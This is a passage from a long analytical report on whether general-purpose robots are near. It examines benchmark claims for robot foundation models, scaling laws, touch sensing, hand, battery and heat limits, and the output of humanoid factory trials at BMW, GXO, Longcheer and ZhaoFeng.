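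The weakest part of his comparison is the assumption that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. A 20-year-old has been alive for about 175,000 hours, a third of what Generalist has recorded, and can do most manual jobs with some training. People have a sense of touch and start with brains and hands shaped by evolution, so robots may need far more experience. But vision-language-action models also start with what a vision-language model learned from the internet. Nobody knows how much data general manual skill takes. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) still treats the shortage of data as the main reason robots have lagged behind chatbots. That seems right as an explanation of the past, but it can't be used to predict when robots will learn general manual work.

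### What the best models have done

Most of the tests of π0.7 used tasks that the robots had some practice with. Ai and colleagues compared the model with specialist versions that the company had tuned for espresso, boxes and laundry. The general model matched them, and it finished more boxes and more loads of varied laundry per hour. Success rates on familiar tasks were often above 90%. This shows that a general model can do each job as well as a specialist, which earlier models usually couldn't do.

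Moving to a different robot was harder. The company had collected most of its laundry data on small, light arms. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on folding shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier. The company had no laundry data for these arms, but the model succeeded 80% of the time. It picked up the cloth with the grippers pointing straight down, which suits the large arms, whereas the small robot's operators had tilted its grippers.

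For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators tried the same task by teleoperating the same arms. They averaged 375 hours of experience but had never folded a shirt with this robot, and they got no practice. They succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model is therefore about as good as an expert operator folding a shirt with an awkward machine for the first time, which is a much lower standard than a person folding one by hand.

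The human success rate of 80.6% comes from 30 attempts, three per operator. An 80% success rate over 30 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 63% to 90%, so the close match with the robot could easily be luck. Thirty pass-or-fail attempts also can't give exactly 80.6% (24 successes are 80.0% and 25 are 83.3%), so the team must have counted or weighted some attempts differently. Ai and colleagues give the robot's result as a percentage, without stating the number of attempts alongside it.

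They also tested whether π0.7 could follow instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. Each of the 14 scenarios had three to six steps, and the model did far better than its predecessors. But they scored the share of individual instructions that the robot carried out, which usually gives a higher number than the share of whole jobs it finished. If a robot gets each step right 90% of the time and failures are independent, it finishes a six-step job only 53% of the time.

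When asked, the model could do some tasks for which nobody had collected data, such as wiping a pair of headphones or scooping rice into a cooker. It couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer from a single instruction, so a person had to talk it through each step ("open the air fryer"). The engineers then trained a second network to give those instructions instead. On five such tasks, the robot did about as well with this network as with a human coach. Overall, Ai and colleagues put success on unfamiliar tasks, or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot, at 60% to 80%.

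Generalist has focused on reliability. Its engineers gave GEN-1 about an hour of robot data for each task and compared it with GEN-0 and with a model without pretraining.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The company's headline averages match these three tasks exactly, so they are weak evidence about manual work in general. Generalist acknowledges that some other tasks it tried didn't reach 99%, and that some jobs need higher rates than that.

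GEN-1 is also fast. It folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for GEN-0 and for Physical Intelligence's first model, π0. A robot folding boxes continuously at that speed with a 1% failure rate would fail on about three boxes an hour.

Generalist also shows long runs without human help: 86 shirts, more than 200 boxes, more than 200 vacuum cleaners and over 1,800 packs of blocks. With a success rate of exactly 99%, a run of 200 successes has only a 13% chance of happening:

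0.99²⁰⁰ = about 0.13

Either the true success rates for boxes and vacuum cleaners are above 99%, or the company chose good runs to show, or the robot sometimes failed and corrected its own mistakes. For the blocks, the true rate must be well above 99%, since a robot with a 99% success rate would almost never succeed 1,800 times in a row.

In August 2026 the company introduced its next model, GEN-1.5, which removed the hour of training. Assodigitale's *Generalist AI presenta GEN-1.5, il modello robotico che impara da una dimostrazione* (2026) reports that a person demonstrates a movement lasting 3 to 12 seconds, and the model tries to reproduce it without any change to its parameters. Over ten short tasks, such as opening zips and lids, it succeeded 59% of the time on average. After brief training on one to five minutes of data, the average rose to 83%. Generalist describes the performance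 as still modest.

*Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes a more surprising test. Researchers taught the robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana, and the robot swept with that instead. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. Ted Xiao, who had worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, called learning a task from one demonstration a "holy grail" of the field and compared the jump to his first use of the language model GPT-3. Generalist itself claims less. It says a few seconds of demonstration can't teach a robot to grasp, so the demonstration mostly brings out a skill the model almost had already.

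Xiao's praise is somewhat more credible because he comes from a rival project. But Physical Intelligence and Generalist designed, ran and scored their own tests. Their results are also hard to compare, since one company emphasises unfamiliar tasks and the other long runs of familiar ones. According to Digitec, Google is doing similar work with Gemini Robotics, a family of models from 2025 that carry out general instructions.

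### Whether more data means better robots

Language models improved according to scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model's error will fall as developers add data, parameters or computation. These formulas gave investors a reason to pay for larger models before anyone had built them. If robots follow similar laws, developers can improve them by spending more, and capable robots may arrive sooner than Brooks's rules of thumb imply.

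Generalist claims to have found such a law:

L = (D_c ÷ D)^α

L is the model's error when it predicts a person's next movement in a particular kind of task, D is the number of recorded movement sequences in its pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants that the engineers fit to their results. To halve the error, a company needs 2^(1/α) times as much data, which is 4 times as much if α is 0.5 and 1,024 times as much if α is 0.1. Even if the law holds perfectly, collecting that much data can be too expensive.

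Generalist trained models on different portions of its 270,000 hours of data, then adapted each to 16 sets of tasks, from building with Lego to packing fast food. Models trained on more data had lower error on all 16. As data increased, a model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Generalist uses the formula to predict performance at handling clothes with a billion movement sequences.

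Lower prediction error doesn't necessarily mean that a robot will fold more shirts. The error is an average over every moment of a recording, and most moments are easy. A robot can track a person's movements closely for a minute and still fail because its gripper closed a centimetre from the collar. It can also fold the shirt well but score badly because it did the steps in a different order from the person.

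Choosing pretraining data by prediction error alone can mean rejecting data that does well on another measure. Generalist compared eight sets of pretraining data using prediction error and a second measure, which checks whether the model's movements resemble ones a person made. One mixture had the highest prediction error in two of the three groups of tasks and the second highest in the third, but it ranked first or second on the other measure in all three.

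The company also tested real robots, in comparisons where the evaluators didn't know which model they were watching. With 5.6 hours of task-specific data, models with more pretraining completed more tasks. The best results, up to 99% in some cases, required more than 550 hours of task-specific data in addition to the pretraining. Over this range, then, success rose as error fell. But the formula predicts only the error, and there is no similar formula for completed tasks, which are what a customer would pay for.

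GEN-1 needed only about an hour of data per task to reach a 99% success rate. Scaling alone doesn't explain this improvement. Pretraining data roughly doubled between GEN-0 and GEN-1, while the average failure rate on the three tasks fell from 36% to 1%. Generalist also added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new ways of running the model, and it hasn't separated their effects from those of the extra data. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that progress is fast, but weaker evidence that it is predictable.

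The content of robot training data seems to matter at least as much as the number of hours. Ai and colleagues retrained their model after removing the most varied fifth of its robot data, and again after removing a random fifth instead. Losing the varied data hurt performance on new tasks much more. Generalist also concluded that quality and variety matter more than volume. Two rival companies with different methods agree on this, which makes it one of the better-supported findings in the field. Counting hours, as both Goldberg and Generalist do, is therefore a poor way to measure how far robots have to go.

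### How general the skills are

It is hard to say which tasks are new to a model with this much training data. Ai and colleagues never collected robot data on cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, but similar appliances appeared in their videos of people and in data from other laboratories. They accept that π0.7 may be "remixing" skills it already had, and argue that this makes little practical difference. That is true for a customer, but it matters for a forecast, because on jobs that have little in common with its training data, the model could do much worse than the 60% to 80% they report.

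The companies don't yet sell a model that can run a customer's robot without being adapted first. Physical Intelligence (2026) wrote in February that robot builders still lacked the ready-made models that software developers take for granted. On 13 October 2026 it opened a service for testing that lets customers adapt its latest models using recordings from their own robots. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, notes that the early users' projects show models adapted with partners, rather than one unchanged model doing every job reliably.

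But a robot can be general-purpose in the economic sense without doing every task on request. If an hour of recordings could replace most of the programming that a new job requires, a factory could move a robot to a different job every week, and small firms that never found automation worthwhile might start buying robots. GEN-1's results suggest that this already works for a few short, repetitive tasks on a table. Extending it to thousands of tasks would be enough for industrial use, even if no robot could do useful work in an unfamiliar house.

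The published tests leave out most of what makes manual jobs difficult. Nearly all the tasks last from a few seconds to a few minutes, and the robots don't have to lift heavy loads, work safely in a crowd or decide what needs doing next, all of which are part of a plumber's working day. Outside researchers could learn a lot by giving several companies' models the same unfamiliar jobs and publishing every attempt, and Physical Intelligence's new service should make that easier.

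The shirt test on the UR5e arms is the best evidence so far for Cotra's view. Those arms were designed for industry, and their operators found them poorly suited to delicate work. With new software and no hardware changes, they still folded laundry successfully about four times out of five. However, all of π0.7's robots have grippers with two parallel jaws, and the company picked tasks that such grippers can do.

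## Whether hands, sensors and bodies are good enough

Robots needed only new software to fold laundry, a task that demands little of their bodies. A robot can fold a T-shirt with a simple gripper accurate to a centimetre or two and a camera to check its grip. Other manual work needs strength, a sense of touch and motors that can run all day. Today's bodies are good enough for some light factory work, where software is the main limit. They aren't good enough to lift an elderly person out of bed, and better software alone won't change that.

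### Why Brooks thinks robots need touch

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that robots can't learn skilled handwork from video because so much of the skill depends on touch. He describes two films from the lab of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numbed, though she can still see what she is doing and has feeling in the rest of her hand. She takes four times as long. She repeatedly fails to pick a match out of the box, can't lift one from the table, and fumbles to turn one the right way round.

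The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to gentle pressure and help a person feel shape and texture. Others respond to the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, so the person can tighten their grip in time. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure how far each muscle has stretched and how hard it is pulling.

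Videos don't record any of this. A hand squeezing a ripe tomato looks much like a hand squeezing a wooden one, though the forces are very different. Tesla and Figure, another American humanoid maker, had announced that they would train robots on videos of people at work, and Brooks thinks they are collecting the wrong data.

Brooks doubts that neural networks can learn dexterity from huge amounts of data in the way they learned speech, images and language. He argues that engineers prepared the data carefully in those three cases. They split sound into short frames and frequency bands, kept neighbouring pixels together, and broke text into tokens. They could build on existing ways of recording speech, pictures and writing for other people to understand later, but nobody has developed an equivalent for touch.

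Brooks also thinks robots are learning the wrong thing. Training usually teaches them to turn current sensor readings into the next movement, whereas a person seems to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. π0.7 partly addresses this with a second network that can plan the robot's next step, but that network doesn't use touch.

One reader objected that the woman in the film had learned to light matches using touch, so her trouble without it didn't show what a robot could learn from other sensors. Another mentioned a woman born without touch who works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that the clerk's dexterity was very different from what factory jobs require. He added that nobody without touch could reach into the pocket of a bag and pick out the right object without looking.

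### Testing robots with and without touch

In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) gave a robot a similar task. They trained it at the Toyota Research Institute to take a marker out of an opaque bag, insert a plug and wipe a whiteboard. Some versions of the software received data from pressure pads on the gripper's two fingers, each with a grid of 32 by 16 sensing points. Some also received images from a camera on the robot's wrist. Every version received images from other cameras and learned from the same demonstrations, about 200 per task.

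| Task | No touch, no wrist camera | Wrist camera only | Touch only | Touch and wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker from a bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Inserting a plug | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

Touch sensing clearly helped, but adding a wrist camera instead gave about half as much improvement. Touch made no difference when the robot placed a rigid block, a task that cameras could easily see. The touch pads are far cruder than human skin, which suggests that a robot can benefit from touch long before its sensors match a person's.

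These results come from one type of robot and a single training run per version. The networks were also small, with about 57 million parameters compared with π0.7's 5 billion, and a larger model might extract more information from its cameras. When the robot already had a wrist camera, adding touch sensing produced only 10 more successes in 60 attempts at inserting a plug, which could be luck.

*Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, a reply to Brooks, suggests that touch helps partly because vision-language-action models are bad at tasks that require even a short memory. A closing gripper can hide the object from the camera, and a model that can't remember where the object was needs another way to find it. Better memory might therefore reduce the need for touch.

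A robot may also need touch only while it is learning. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one network with touch sensors, then trained a second, camera-only network to imitate its movements and internal calculations. On four real tasks, the second network succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a network trained without any help from touch. The network with working touch sensors reached 76.25%, only three more successes in 80 attempts than the camera-only network that imitated it. If this works more widely, companies could collect touch data in laboratories and sell robots without the sensors, and Brooks will have been right about the data but too pessimistic about the robots. Even with touch sensors, though, the robot inserted a USB plug only a quarter of the time.

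Researchers can also record touch from people. In *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), success on three tasks rose as researchers added more human demonstrations to a fixed amount of robot data, and it was still rising at the largest amount they tested. They made only ten attempts per task, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But companies could collect touch data this way without using a robot for every hour of recording.

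### Precise work with simple grippers

Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, raised a common reply to Brooks. Lidar and radar make up for some of what a car's cameras miss compared with a human eye, and infrared or other sensors might do the same for touch. Brooks doesn't object to this, and told a reader that he was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras alone.

Robots with only cameras and simple grippers have nevertheless done better than some experts expected. In September 2025 Benjie Holson, a roboticist who worked with Brooks at Robust AI, published 15 household challenges that he thought would be very hard for such robots. He explained in IEEE Spectrum that spraying window cleaner requires a strong finger that moves independently. He expected the challenges to take years, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

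Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within four months, by that magazine's count. Its robots used a key, spread peanut butter and washed a greasy pan. In a passage quoted in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, Holson admitted he had been wrong to think these tasks needed force feedback or hands with many fingers.

But the robots weren't reliable. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%, after less than nine hours of data collection for most tasks. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI (2026), reports that the robots completed ten challenges but took four to ten times as long as a person on nearly all of them. By its account, nobody had announced a solution to the harder set that Holson published in January 2026, which includes hammering a nail and catching an egg.

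Even one success shows that a robot's body can do a task, so the low success rate is mostly a problem of control. But two of Holson's hardest challenges were impossible with the robot's gripper, which was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool. The company planned to fix the sleeve problem in its next gripper.

Fact ​jobs are narrower, and simple hands are often good enough for them. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) describes a robot that inserted four kinds of rigid connector without a failure, but took 27 seconds each time. It also reports that the Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug flexible cables into battery packs, and that CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed. Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle for robots is handling new objects and working in new places, which is mostly a software problem. They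 suspect, for example, that Physical Intelligence's robot had learned to open only the particular locks it practised on.

### Controlling force as well as position

Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, goes further than Cotra. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), he says that people who blame the hardware are "making excuses", because a robot becomes extremely capable when a person teleoperates it. If an operator can do a job with a robot and the software can't, the body is good enough for that job. But an operator's failure doesn't prove the body is inadequate, since most operators can't feel what the robot is touching.

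Other roboticists in the article think robots also need to control force. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, acknowledges that vision-language-action models mostly learn to move between positions. Engineers have known how to control force for more than 40 years. They program an arm to behave as if a spring and a shock absorber connected its hand to the target:

force = stiffness × (target position − actual position) − damping × speed

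Suppose a robot wiping a window aims one centimetre too deep. If its arm has a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, it presses on the glass with 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag. If the stiffness is 200 newtons per metre, it presses with 2 newtons. Engineers can make the arm soft towards the glass and stiff along it, so the robot presses gently but still wipes in a straight line.

According to Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, this method requires detailed knowledge of the robot, the task and the surroundings, so it is hard to use in a general-purpose robot. Many robots avoid the problem by moving slowly. Atlas, for example, moves slowly when it grasps car parts, but gracefully when it touches only the floor.

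Some apparent hardware limits are limits of software and data. In many newer legged robots, the current in a motor is nearly proportional to the force it produces, so the motor can also serve as a force sensor. But the videos and demonstrations that companies use for training leave out much of the force information. Brooks thinks motors can't replace all touch sensors, because some sensing has to happen in the skin where the hand meets the object.

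### Human and robot hands

The best jointed robot hands have about as many independent movements as a human hand, but they sense much less and probably have a far shorter working life.

| | Human hand | Jointed robot hand | Two-jaw gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent movements | About 21 in the fingers and thumb | 22 in the hand Tesla announced in 2024 | Usually 1 |
| Force | Roughly 300 to 500 newtons in an adult's grip | Too little for real industrial use, according to Brooks in 2025 | Enough for many factory jobs |
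| Touch sensing | About 17,000 receptors | Far less than a human hand | Often none; 512 points per finger in Toyota's test |
| Service life | Decades, with healing | Too short for real industrial use, according to Brooks | Long enough for regular factory use |

Jointed hands cost from about $2,000 for simple research designs to around $100,000 for the most elaborate, but service life can matter more than price. A $10,000 pair adds $10 to every hour of work if it lasts 1,000 hours, but only 50 cents if it lasts 20,000. CATL's deployment suggests that Brooks's verdict on industrial hands may be becoming outdated, though one company's claim about one task is weak evidence of how long such hands last.

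Brooks sees much more progress in suction grippers, which have become far better over the past eight years at picking items out of jumbled piles. A soft suction cup bends to fit what it picks up, so the software doesn't have to control every point of contact. Packaging companies have helped by choosing plastic bags that suction won't tear.

Lee suggests adapting more of the world to robots in the same way. If reliable robots were cheap, people could fit machines with bigger knobs, so robots with poor hands could still do most jobs. Cotra wants to know whether $100 million would be enough to develop a great hand, or whether nobody knows how to make one. If money is the main obstacle, a profitable robot industry could remove it fairly quickly.

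### Heat, batteries and wear

A motor's turning force is roughly proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current. Doubling the load therefore produces about four times as much heat. A robot's leg motors heat up even when it is just holding a crouch.

In 2025 researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built a system that lets a person control a humanoid's whole body. Understanding AI reports that the motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes, and the robot would shut down and collapse if it ran too long. Tedrake's test wouldn't reveal this problem, because a person can teleoperate a robot skilfully in the minutes before it overheats.

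In the same article, Reyk Knuhtsen, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, says that by July 2026 Unitree's G1 could work for five to 15 minutes and then rest for ten. A year or two earlier, it could carry a couple of kilograms for about five minutes, then needed 30 to 60 minutes to cool. Over an eight-hour shift, the improvement raises its working time from about an hour or less to between 2.7 and 4.8 hours. The G1 is cheap, and more expensive humanoids may cope better with heat.

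Batteries are less of a problem in a factory than their short running times suggest. Tesla's 2022 design for Optimus had a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery and used about 500 watts when walking briskly. If it averaged that much all the time, it would run for:

2,300 watt-hours ÷ 500 watts = 4.6 hours

The battery would last 23 hours at 100 watts, Tesla's figure for sitting. Heavy lifting could use more power than walking. These figures are also for a design, rather than measurements of a robot at work.

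Swapping batteries makes running time much less important. Suppose a battery takes two hours to charge. A robot that stops to recharge can work 70% of the time if it runs for 4.6 hours per charge, and 33% of the time if it runs for one hour. If each robot can instead get a fresh battery in three minutes, those figures rise to 99% and 95%. Swapping requires extra batteries, about 0.4 for each 4.6-hour robot and two for each one-hour robot, plus a person or machine to change them.

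Wear is harder to avoid. Suppose joints fail at random, each after 50,000 hours of running on average, and any failed joint stops the robot. An arm with seven joints will then stop about once every 7,100 hours, while a humanoid with 80 joints will stop about once every 625 hours, or every 26 days of continuous work. Making each joint more reliable helps, and so does using fewer joints, which is one advantage of a simple gripper.

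Some faults appear only after long use. Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker, found that a few of its robots had legs that failed whenever the robots crouched and worked when they stood up. After thousands of steps, a circuit board had bent enough for crouching to disconnect a cable. Better AI might have helped engineers find the cause sooner, but the robots still had to take those steps before the fault appeared.

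### Which jobs today's bodies can do

| Limit | Light factory work | Household or care work | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch and force | Matters mainly for assembly and inserting parts | Matters for many chores and all physical care | Better in laboratories |
| Hands | Grippers and suction cups can do many jobs | The variety of objects often defeats them | Simple grippers can do more; jointed hands have improved slowly |
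| Heat | Limits lifting and crouching | Limits lifting people | Eased on the G1 |
| Batteries | A minor problem with swapping or a power cable | A minor problem for chores that can wait | Little evidence of large gains |
| Wear | Can make a robot too expensive to use | The same, with no technician nearby | Too few robots have worked long enough to tell |
| Strength for their weight | Rarely matters with small parts | Prevents most physical care | Many makers have introduced lighter, weaker robots |

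For light factory work, short service life is the hardware limit most likely to offset the benefits of better software. Factories can work around other limits by keeping spare batteries, holding parts in place and giving heavy boxes to other machines. But if a robot's hands wear out every few weeks, it may cost more than the worker it replaces, even with very good software.

Robots need only modestly better bodies to do many household chores. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot working while its owner is out could take five times as long as a person and still be useful, so it could pause to cool or recharge. A narrower gripper would let it reach inside sleeves, and small touch sensors would help it find things its cameras can't see.

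Physical care is much harder. Brooks notes that many makers have turned to lightweight robots, which do less damage if they fall but aren't strong enough to support an elderly person. A care robot would have to hold someone who suddenly loses their balance without bruising them. Brooks thinks no current robot can sense and control force nearly well enough to do this safely, and expects a specialized machine working alongside a human carer to be more useful than a humanoid.

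## What robots achieve and cost at work

Light factory work suits today's humanoids best, but few of those sold so far do it. Most documented trials involve 15 robots or fewer, each doing one simple job such as loading parts into a machine. The robots have become very reliable on at least one of these jobs. Their speed is harder to establish because makers rarely publish a comparison with a human worker's.

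### What buyers use humanoids for

About 70% of the 5,215 humanoids that Unitree sold in 2025 went to universities and research institutions, according to The Robot Report. In the company's listing prospectus, research and education account for 73.6% of humanoid revenue and industry for only about 9%, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*.

The prospectus, as quoted by Live in the Future, attributes roughly 50% to 70% of that 9% industrial share to robots that show visitors around company premises. That leaves about 3% to 4.5% of humanoid revenue for manufacturing, inspection and other industrial uses. If those customers paid average prices, they bought about 140 to 235 robots.

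Tesla is keeping the Optimus robots it builds in 2026 for its own tests and data collection, according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica*. AgiBot has more industrial customers. It expected to deliver more than 1,000 robots by the end of the year for chip production, car parts, logistics and commercial services, according to *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* (Zhang, 2026). China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, and 1,000 would be 2% to 2.5% of that. The shipment forecast looks too high, but 1,000 is still only about 7% of the roughly 14,300 robots AgiBot had shipped by the end of September.

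Trials in the car industry still seem to involve only single- or double-digit numbers of robots per plant, as the IFR observed. The German car-parts supplier Schaeffler said it had "several humanoids in pilot phases", according to All About Industries.

Analysts at the bank HSBC wrote in July 2026 that the surge in shipments "could be illusionary" unless the robots' AI improved significantly, Fortune (2026) reports.

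### Figure's robots at BMW

The best-known trial took place in 2025 at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. A humanoid called Figure 02 took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed three of them on a fixture, to within 5 millimetres, and conventional robot arms then welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts loaded. The customer confirms these totals, since BMW Group gives almost the same numbers. They imply:

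90,000 parts ÷ 1,250 hours = 72 parts an hour

72 ÷ 3 = 24 loads an hour, or one every 150 seconds

Figure's target was 84 seconds per load, so on average the robot worked at a little over half the required pace. It may have been fast enough but often had to wait for the next car, since 90,000 parts for 30,000 cars works out to one three-part load per car.

Figure also aimed to load more than 99% of parts sets correctly in each shift, with no human interventions. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that the trial used two robots and that Figure didn't say how well they met any of its targets. BMW's announcement doesn't give these results either. A ten-hour shift at 24 loads an hour has 240 loads, so even a 99% success rate would leave two or three bad ones, which the robot would have to correct itself to get through the shift without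 human help.

Confirmation from the customer matters because Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had overstated the project. In February 2025 he wrote that a "fleet of robots" was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesman told Fortune (2025) that only one robot was working at a time, practising a single task outside production hours. The robot moved to live production around March.

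Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" without giving a number, and says the forearm failed most often. It retired the robots when it introduced its next model, Figure 03. BMW has since given Figure 03 a harder job at Spartanburg. Torka, in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, describes the job as taking jumbled parts from large containers and sorting them into the order the assembly line needs. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls this a first demonstration and gives no output data.

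BMW also planned to pilot AEON, a wheeled humanoid from the sensor and software company Hexagon, in Leipzig from summer 2026. All About Industries' *Humanoid Robots in Series Production at BMW in Germany* reports that AEON finishes its task there in 26 seconds. BMW's decision to continue suggests it found the first trial useful, though these are still pilots.

### Digit in a Georgia warehouse

Agility's humanoid, Digit, has been doing paid work for longer. In June 2024 GXO, which runs warehouses for other companies, put a "small fleet" of Digits to work at a site in Georgia for the clothing brand Spanx (Crowe 2024, *Agility Robotics’ Digit humanoid lands first official job*). The robots take plastic storage boxes called totes from wheeled robots and put them on a conveyor. By November 2025 the Digits had moved more than 100,000 totes, according to Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000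 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025).

This is a modest amount of work for 17 months. There were about 365 weekdays between the two announcements, so the fleet averaged around 275 totes a weekday, or 34 an hour over an eight-hour shift. A single robot could have done that by moving one tote every 105 seconds. The robots may have worked only on some days, or had few totes to move, so the total is weak evidence of their speed. Agility's announcement gives no running hours or intervention rate, and according to Robotics 24/7's *GXO signs multi-year agreement for use of humanoid robots from Agility Robotics*, the companies didn't specify the fleet's size.

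### Eight robots on a tablet line

AgiBot has published the most convincing reliability figures. Its Genie G2 robots work at a Longcheer tablet factory in Nanchang, China, where they pick tablets off a conveyor, insert them into testing machines and separate the good ones from the faulty. In April 2026 four robots worked a livestreamed eight-hour shift, according to Our Today's *Chinese humanoid robots deployed on assembly lines for precision tasks* (2026). CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports that they completed 2,283 tasks without an error.

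A longer livestream followed in June, with eight robots over six days. The company, in AGIBOT (2026), reports more than 64 hours of operation, 64,828 tasks, 17,625 tablets and a success rate of 99.99%. China Daily describes the robots as working around the clock, but 64 hours in six days is about 11 hours a day. That matches the factory's schedule of 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., which Zhang reports. If all eight robots worked throughout:

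64,828 tasks ÷ 64 hours ÷ 8 robots = about 127 tasks an hour each, or one every 28 seconds

CnTechPost reports that one operation takes 18 to 20 seconds. If an operation is the same as a task, the robots spent about a third of their time waiting.

Zhang describes one failure, early in the livestream, when a robot lost its connection to the test equipment, two tablets ended up stacked together, and a person had to step in. The robot was working again about two minutes later. Two tablets out of 17,625 is about 0.01%, so this incident could account for the entire reported failure rate. AgiBot hasn't published a full count of interventions, and there may have been others that didn't affect the success rate.

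It took months to make the robots this reliable. They had been working on a secondary line since December 2025, and engineers had fixed about 60 problems, including sensor misreadings that made robots collide. AgiBot told China Daily that the first workstation took about four months to go live and later copies took one to two weeks. Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics business, says engineers still have to train the robots for every new application, so the G2 is so far general-purpose mainly in the sense that AgiBot can retrain it.

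The sources disagree about speed. Our Today describes the robots as "almost comparable to human workers", but after the June trial Li said that matching human pace with very high reliability was "the key problem we still need to solve". Li is more believable because he works for the customer and helped organise the trial, which gave him little reason to play down its results. Neither company has published how long a person takes to do the same task.

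In April the companies expected to have 100 robots on production lines by the third quarter. In July AgiBot still cited eight robots on the tablet line, which had run for 105 days by then, according to LeiTech.

### A direct comparison with a human worker

City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* compares robots' speed with human workers', a comparison the other trials lack. Humanoids from the Chinese maker Leju load parts into machines at ZhaoFeng Mechanical, which makes wheel bearings. One load takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds and a skilled worker about 15, so the robot works at roughly 40% of the worker's speed. ZhaoFeng and Leju want to cut the robot's time to 15 seconds.

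After a year, the robots had run for about 1,000 hours and handled more than 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. The article gives two figures for the number of robots, about a dozen and 15. If each had run for 1,000 hours, it would have handled only four or five parts an hour, which is implausibly few. The 1,000 hours is therefore probably the combined total, or about 65 to 85 hours per robot.

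Conventional robot arms can do similar jobs in 10 seconds. ZhaoFeng uses humanoids partly because small and medium-sized factories often switch products, and arms are hard to adapt each time. The humanoids also collect training data. According to the article, simulation and practice grounds aren't enough to get the success rate above 98%, because they don't reproduce the oil stains, changing light and misplaced parts found in a real factory.

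| Trial | Robots | Running time | Output | Average pace | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure at BMW, 2025 | 2 | 1,250 hours | 90,000 parts | One load of three parts every 150 seconds | Not disclosed |
| Digit at GXO, June 2024 to November 2025 | A "small fleet" | Not disclosed | 100,000 totes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| AgiBot at Longcheer, June 2026 | 8 | 64 hours | 64,828 tasks | One task per robot every 28 seconds | At least one intervention |
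| Leju at ZhaoFeng, first year | 12 to 15 | 1,000 hours, probably combined | 60,000 parts | One part a minute | Not disclosed |

### Plans for larger fleets

By late 2026 companies were planning much larger deployments. In November GXO and Apptronik, a Texas humanoid maker, announced plans to deploy up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots over four years. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the rollout depends on trials, starting in 2027, that must meet agreed productivity and safety targets. GXO will rent the robots as a service. It evidently still wants proof before it commits to humanoids on a large scale, more than two years after it began using Digit.

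In *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory*, Koetsier (2026) interviewed the president of Hexagon's robotics business about putting 1,000 AEON robots to work. Hexagon Robotics expects AEON to enter production at BMW by the end of 2026 (*New milestone with BMW Group*). Shanghai's government has the largest target, 8,000 humanoids on production lines by 2028, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*.

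Zhan Kun, who manages AgiBot's supply chain, told China Daily that finding enough jobs in which the robots made commercial sense was a bigger obstacle to their commercial use than manufacturing capacity. His statement is more credible because AgiBot sells robots and has an incentive to overstate demand.

### Why the intervention rate matters so much

Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether self-driving taxis are profitable. The same reasoning applies to factory robots, because every intervention uses up some of the labour that the robot was meant to save:

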